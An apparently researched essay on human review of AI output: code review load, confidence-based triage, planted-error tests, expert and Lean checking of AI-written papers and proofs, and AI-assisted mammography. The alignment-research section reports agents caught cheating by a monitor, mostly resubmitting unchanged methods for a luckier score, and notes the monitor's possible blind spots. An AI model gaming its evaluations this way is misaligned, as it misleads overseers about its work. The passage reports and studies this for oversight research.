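Many teams now have an AI system comment on a pull request before or instead of a person. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the mandate. But they measured how often the company used AI reviewers, not how many defects those reviewers caught, and they note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI reviewers.

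The benefit of AI review depends partly on what people do afterward. If it removes the obvious mistakes, human reviewers can spend their time on whether the code does what the business needs. But "no problems found" could also reassure them, as passing checks did in the silent-defect experiment. An AI reviewer that sees only the code and its description may not know that refunds reduce a bill, and if it resembles the model that wrote the code, it may make the same wrong assumption. It would then miss the error, just as two human reviewers miss the same problem when they rely on the same misleading summary.

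Giving the AI reviewer more evidence might help. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer could have caught many of the failures they studied by reading the evidence the agents had ignored. By contrast, restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. They inferred this from records of the runs and didn't test such a reviewer.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article that Anthropic published to promote the product, describes an engineer at Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own coding. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he turns auto mode off and reads each review before it goes out. Vorwerck doesn't say how often the engineer finds a mistake.

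A team could measure what AI review adds by giving the same defective pull requests to two groups of human reviewers, only one of which sees an AI review, and comparing how many defects each group catches. It could also count separately how many of the defects missed by the AI each group catches.

### The same reviewers with twice the work

Suppose the reviewers at the online shop have 50 hours a week between them. They receive 100 pull requests and spend half an hour on each. Ten contain a silent defect, and the reviewers catch half of these, so five defects a week reach customers. The shop then adopts agents, and the same reviewers receive 200 pull requests a week, 20 of them with a silent defect.

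The shop could keep reviewing each pull request for half an hour and let the ones it can't get to wait. But the queue would grow by 100 pull requests a week, and after two months a new one would wait about two months for a review.

It could instead give each pull request 15 minutes. Reviewers would presumably catch a smaller share of the defects, but measuring the drop would require testing. The table uses an assumed drop from 50% to 30%.

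The last option is to review half of the pull requests properly and merge the rest unread. The result depends on how well the team chooses which half to review.

| Response | Reviewed each week | Defects caught | Defects that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 of 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Let the queue grow | 100 of 200 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 minutes each | 200 of 200 | 6 | 14 |
| Full review of a random half | 100 of 200 | 5 | 15 |
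| Full review of a half with 80% of the defects | 100 of 200 | 8 | 12 |
| Full review of a half with all the defects | 100 of 200 | 10 | 10 |

The number of defects that reach customers stays at five a week only if the queue grows, which holds back half the work. Even if the shop could identify every defective pull request in advance, reviewers would still miss half the defects, so twice as many would reach customers as before. To release twice as much code without releasing more defects, the shop would need either better code or reviewers who catch 75% of defects.

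Short reviews are better than selective ones if

catch rate of a short review > *s* × catch rate of a full review,

where *s* is the share of defects in the pull requests that the shop chooses to review. If it chooses at random, *s* is one-half, and a short review is better as long as it catches more than 25% of defects. If the chosen half contains 80% of the defects, the short review would have to catch more than 40%.

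The company He and colleagues studied used all three responses. Pull requests took longer from start to finish, a smaller share received comments, and some merged without human review. Managers are probably most likely to overlook shallow reviews, because the record still shows an approval. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how deeply, as well as for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can merge without human review and to track the code that nobody reads.

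### How an agent's confidence affects the review workload

Selective review requires a way to tell which work is likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested the agent's stated confidence as a possible signal. Their agents audited patients' medical records, for example to decide whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence rating. The proposed system would accept verdicts above a chosen confidence level and send the rest to a person.

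If *k* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *q* the share of these that are right, and *r* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

share of final verdicts that are right = *kq* + (1 − *k*)*r*.

Chatrath and colleagues chose the confidence level for each agent using 375 cases and tested it on another 375. They wanted to be 95% confident that at least 76% of final verdicts would be right. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first set and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

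The reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. If each agent was as accurate on the second set of cases as on the first, the published figures imply that, out of every 100 cases, Sonnet 5 sent about 30 to a person, of which 16 were wrong. GPT-5.4 sent about 39, of which 14 were wrong. Its reviewers would check about a third more cases and see fewer errors. A company that compared the two agents only by their accuracy would miss this difference.

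No people took part in the review stage, and Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. They calculated the lowest figure at which each agent would still meet the target, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If reviewers corrected only 39% of the wrong verdicts, as participants did in the silent-defect experiment, and left the right ones alone, about 67% of Sonnet 5's reviewed cases and 78% of GPT-5.4's would end up right. That is roughly the minimum for Sonnet 5 but too few for GPT-5.4. Clinicians may do much better, but the saving in review time depends on how well they do.

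The 76% target is also low for most serious work. With a target of 85%, all 16 systems tested had to send more than 90% of their cases to a person. Some agents also gave confidence ratings that were too coarse to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and no confidence cut-off met the target without sending every case to a person.

These were medical audits, so it is unclear whether a coding agent's confidence would reveal silent defects. An agent that failed to consider refunds might still report high confidence in its code. The online shop could also select pull requests by how much damage a mistake would do, and always review changes to payments or customer records. Reviewers might not catch more defects this way, but the ones they missed would do less damage.

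### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The catch rates in the shop example are invented, but a real company could measure its own by planting errors. The silent-defect experiment was a laboratory test of this kind.

To test its reviewers at work, a software team could plant defects in new pull requests that are similar to ones customers have reported. This would give a more realistic result than inventing obvious mistakes. The team would also need to include correct pull requests, to measure false alarms, and automatically block any planted defects that reviewers miss from reaching customers.

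A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted defects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. But at half an hour each, 100 extra reviews would take up the shop's entire 50 hours for a week, so it would have to spread them over several months. Each reviewer would see only a few planted defects, so the result is more useful for judging the review process than for ranking individual reviewers.

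The mix of defects matters as much as the number. A test with only errors like the refund mistake would have given a catch rate of 75%, while one with only errors like the booking mistake would have given 8%. To know whether reviewers are improving, the shop should report the rate for each type separately and use the same mix each time. Planting too many defects would also distort the result, because reviewers who expect to find something look harder.

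Tests that measure reviewers might also improve their later reviews if they are promptly told what they missed, since participants in the experiment did better after seeing their results. But the benefit of a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task, so an occasional test may not keep people alert for long.

### Limiting the load on each reviewer

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". A company can try to prevent this by limiting how much work each reviewer takes on. In the shop, reserving half an hour for each review would limit the team to 100 pull requests a week. The other 100 would have to wait, and managers would have to choose openly between hiring reviewers, producing less and letting some code through unread.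 Without a limit, reviewers may quietly make that choice themselves by reading less.

The shop could use planted errors to help set the limit. It could measure the share of them that reviewers catch when handling 10, 15 and 20 pull requests a week, then choose the highest load at which that share remains acceptable. The shop would have to assign the loads itself, because if reviewers chose their own, the busiest might be the most skilled. The limit should also take account of size and difficulty, because a limit based only on the number of pull requests would encourage people to submit larger ones.

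Such a limit protects the time available for a review, but it can't ensure that the reviewer uses that time well. In the silent-defect experiment, no task had a fixed time limit, and most people who missed a defect had never tested the requirement that the code violated.

It also does little to reduce the number of incoming pull requests. If agents add to the queue overnight, as they do at Nuro, a company may also need to limit how many unreviewed pull requests each developer's agents can have open.

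## Judging research results produced by AI

A research result can be wrong or worthless even if the experiments ran without errors and the paper is finished, just as software can pass its tests and still have silent defects. Reviewers may be tempted to rely on these signs of completeness because checking a result can take far longer than an agent took to produce it. They also often don't know the right answer, whereas a code reviewer usually knows what the program is supposed to do.

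### Two finished papers that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two research papers that were not yet public, then asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as a conference submission. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers knew the subject in depth because they had spent months on the same questions.

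Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 each for model use and a separate budget for computing. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make a paper look better, but the original authors rejected both papers.

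| Reviewer's score | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The main problem was that the experiments did not support the conclusions. In the tables project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none reliably detected changed data, and then argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that "a huge leap". The conclusion would not follow even if every experiment were sound. He also found that the work largely repeated two earlier studies, which only someone who knew those studies would notice.

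David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five main traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. A table of results can't show whether the traits were hand-picked, because it doesn't include the ones the agent could have chosen instead.

The agents had already received much of the experts' criticism from an AI reviewer, to which they could send drafts. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But it listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The experts contributed by recognising which flaws were fatal. The AI reviewer may not have been a good judge, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

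Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents also had to deliver a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same faults appeared. The reviewers' bias could have lowered the scores, but it can't explain a faulty inference that any reader can check.

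Reviews this thorough are hard to get because they take days of an expert's time. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased model produced them while working on about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Experts could not review papers at that rate, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also supplied a version that a computer can check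 for about 42% of the main results.

These versions are in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It can check a million lines that nobody has read, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can understand it.

Lean can't tell whether the theorem in the code is the one its author had in mind. Take the twin prime conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and the conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. In other words, for every number *n* there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. Lean can express this in one line, where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ℕ is the set of whole numbers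 from zero up:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

Now suppose that whoever writes the code forgets the condition that *p* must be larger than *n*:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

This version is easy to prove. For any *n*, *p* = 3 works because 3 and 5 are both prime. Lean would accept the proof because every step is valid, but the proof establishes only that at least one pair of twin primes exists.

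The mistake can also be in a definition. Suppose the theorem includes the missing condition but relies on the author's definition of "prime", which mistakenly counts every odd number. Then *p* = 2*n* + 1 always works, because it is larger than *n*, and both it and *p* + 2 are odd. Someone who read the theorem without looking up the definition would think it stated the twin prime conjecture correctly.

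A person therefore has to check the statement and every definition it depends on, but can leave the proof to Lean. The statement and definitions are usually much less to read than the proof, but checking them requires knowledge of the subject.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean version addressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

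In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Outsiders could not have written such tests from the announcement because, as the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* complained, it did not explain exactly what "existence" meant.

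A Lean proof can also differ from the paper published with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the proof that mathematicians are reading in the paper.

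### What mathematicians have found in the 722 manuscripts

Somebody has to check every proof step for the 58% of main results without a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would reject a proof with an error like that. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs.

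Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts who examined the papers, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its internal audit found the problems. If OpenAI is right, the case is evidence for the company's own checks rather than for outside review.

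The three withdrawals out of 722, about 0.4%, include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, like the revert rates discussed earlier, so this figure is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the manuscripts that have no Lean version.

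Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help people judge the ones it claims to have solved. Even a careful screening process can release many errors if the model fails often enough. As a made-up example, suppose the model produced wrong proofs for 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's screening let through only 2% of them. Then 72 of the 372 families would be wrong. Lean would have rejected these proofs, so all 72 would be among the roughly 216 families without a Lean version, making a third of those wrong.

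Outside mathematicians have been slower to confirm results than to find faults, because one wrong sign can invalidate a proof, while confirming it requires following every step. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed them, and early press reports mention no manuscript that an outsider had fully confirmed by reading it.

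Even a Lean proof may leave experts with little they can use. One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that "we're pretty sure" the proof is right and pointed to its Lean version, but added that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Mathematicians can therefore have good reason to believe a theorem before they understand why it is true, but they still need to understand the argument to apply its ideas elsewhere.

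### Scoring automated alignment researchers

Few fields have anything as exact as Lean. Many AI researchers rely instead on benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a scoring rule. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used benchmarks to score agents doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents worked on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and using the scores to improve their next attempt.

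The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On each benchmark,

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which is zero if any of the shares is zero. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores zero, though its ordinary average is 50%. This prevents an agent from doing well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another.

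The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues also hid one whole benchmark for each of the ten problems. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better in nearly all of the simulated conversations, which another Claude model conducted and graded. These results are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did not just fit the methods to particular tests.

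The scores are weaker evidence that the methods left the models' other abilities intact. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if its score on a general test fell by clearly more than chance could explain. Because the tests were small, a drop of about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they stayed the same.

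The comparison with human researchers also has limits. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on. But the people could not test their ideas and try again. The agents' result was the highest of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead could be luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

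A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision on each suspected case, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

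People decided what to measure. They chose the ten problems and inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that the answer key was right and that the questions elicited the intended behaviour rather than confusion. This resembles checking that a Lean file states the right theorem, because a method can score well on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. But it is much less exact. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a random sample of 25 has about a 28% chance of missing them all.

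People can also read the short paper that an agent had to write about each method before seeing the method's score. A second monitor compared this paper with the code, and the agent couldn't change its explanation afterwards to suit the result. The papers make human review possible, though nobody would have time to study all 1,601 closely.

Much alignment research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that in such research, agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to this research. This research is more like the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, where the agents had no fixed score to improve and stopped at weak conclusions.

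### A dispute over who discovered an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (Anthropic, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The scientists had asked the agents to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which Anthropic says it then narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

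Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. His group had used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. He had also worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material.

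Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Both accounts could be true. Mestre could have found the system first, and Claude could have found it again without his help. Calling the finding "novel" would then be accurate only if the word means previously unpublished. Dated drafts could settle whether Mestre was first. Investigators would need Anthropic's training records as well as the agents' traces to establish whether Claude worked independently, because a trace might not show what a model had learned in training.

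The answer also affects how much the finding can be trusted, because Mestre's work helps confirm Claude's only if the two searches were independent. Even then, an error in the 2022 data could have affected both.

Expert readers can sometimes determine whether a result is new, as they did with an earlier set of results from OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. After studying the nearly 250-page paper, experts told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. They could find this because the earlier work was public. A biologist reviewing Anthropic's enzyme paper could not have found Mestre's drafts by searching journals.

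## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Radiologists screen for breast cancer by examining mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, mostly from women who feel well. Many mistakes are discovered within two years, whereas mathematicians may wait years to learn whether an AI-written proof is right. If doctors later diagnose cancer in a woman whose scan looked clear, researchers can go back and review what the radiologist saw.

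Screening also resembles reviewing agents' actions because there are many cases and few are bad. Radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Without AI, radiologists in the Swedish trial described below found about five cancers per 1,000 women. Every examination contains the same standard views, so researchers can compare thousands of similar decisions by trained specialists.

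Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. Counting them is an imperfect way to measure missed cancers. The count can be too high, because some interval cancers show no visible signs on the screening mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%). The count can also be too low, because a slow-growing cancer that a reader missed may not cause symptoms within two years.

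### How MASAI divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to have their mammograms read with or without AI. For the half without AI, two radiologists read each examination, as is usual. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so even these two readings were not independent.

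For the other half, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also flagged roughly the top 1%. If it failed to produce a score, the examination went through the usual reading without AI (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

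The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the images without marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, each with its own score. They could clear the woman, recall her for more tests, or refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

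Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected a high score to make them more suspicious, so they would miss fewer cancers, and a low score to make them less suspicious, so they would raise fewer false alarms.

### What the trial found

The table combines the counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

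| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that AI "reduced interval cancers", but also quoted the researchers as saying that the trial was not designed to be large enough to show an improvement.

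The higher catch rate also needs careful interpretation. In this trial,

catch rate = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply that only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards (about 82, compared with 93 without AI). Chance may explain part of the gap between 76 and 11. Even with 93 interval cancers, the catch rate would have risen to 78.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Most of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have surfaced after the follow-up period, or never. Finding them early could save lives, but it could also lead doctors to treat cancers that would have done no harm. It is somewhat reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

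### How the risk score directed attention

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by risk score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The last column below assumes that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, the speed the researchers used to estimate the time saved, and leaves out meetings about difficult cases.

| Risk score | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
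|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | about 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | about half an hour |

The 7% of examinations with the highest score contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. In this group, half of the recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, 98% of recalls were false alarms, though radiologists recalled some of these women because they had reported symptoms such as a lump.

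At least one person read every examination, and the score decided whether a second person did too. If clinics had left examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread, they would have avoided about two-thirds of the readings and 253 false alarms, but missed six cancers that the radiologists found. MASAI doesn't settle whether that would be acceptable. Gommers does not think the results support replacing radiologists, according to AJMC.

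A good risk score is also less useful for finding the cancers that people miss. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older version of the AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Many interval cancers leave no visible sign, which probably explains much of the gap. But under MASAI's rules, more than half of the interval cancers would still have gone to a single reader.

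### Whether the radiologists corrected the AI

In MASAI, the AI group differed from the other group in the number of readers, the scores the readers saw and the marks on the images, so the trial can't separate their effects. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, and it didn't test whether radiologists would notice deliberately wrong scores.

The trial does show that radiologists were willing to reject false alarms. They were told to recall all women in the top-risk group except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655, overruling the AI's strongest warning about 400 times. The whole AI group had only about 82 interval cancers, so at least 79% of the women they cleared did not have an interval cancer.

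The opposite mistake, a low score for a visible cancer, is closer to an automated reviewer allowing a harmful command. Radiologists sometimes corrected this mistake, finding six cancers among mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. The published counts by score don't show what share of such cancers radiologists caught, because they don't include the number missed.

Some researchers hide the AI's results from radiologists to keep their judgments more independent of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. A high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hiding the results has not clearly worked better than MASAI's approach. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which one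 radiologist plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. They suggest that MASAI's different software and its practice of showing readers the AI's output may explain its larger gain.

### When researchers make the AI wrong on purpose

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment that directly measured what MASAI could not. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

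| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. The averages in the table imply overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced radiologists did as well as the suggestions alone, and even they missed more than half of the planted errors.

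These radiologists were not treating patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a clinic would tolerate. Some wrong categories would also make little difference to a patient, since the lowest two both mean that a scan shows nothing worrying. The results may also differ from MASAI's because Dratsch's radiologists received a complete answer for each scan. MASAI's radiologists received a score and had to examine the images before turning on the AI's marks, so they may have formed more of their own opinion. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists could rely on the AI too much if it proves dependable.

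In newer experiments, experience helped readers, but by differing amounts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion 63% of the time without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time with or without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the comparison doesn't cover aneurysms that the AI missed.

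AI can mislead clinicians even when they have been warned about it or when it improves their average performance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In a pathology study, AI improved overall performance but led readers to make mistakes on hard cases. Skitka found the same pattern among students using a simulated flight display.

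AI can also change people's confidence without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. They sometimes said they changed the category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. An organisation that sends uncertain cases to a second reviewer would therefore do better to record the first reviewer's confidence before they see the AI's answer.

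Researchers have begun similar experiments with language models, which can supply a written interpretation as well as a number. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, some of the interpretations were wrong. The researchers counted a response as automation bias only if the trainee gave the same wrong answer as the AI. This excludes unrelated mistakes, but it can still count trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

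### Detection after clinicians get used to AI

Using AI could also weaken the skill people need to notice its mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

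In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In about three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. Loss of skill or attention could explain the drop, but the clinics also got busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

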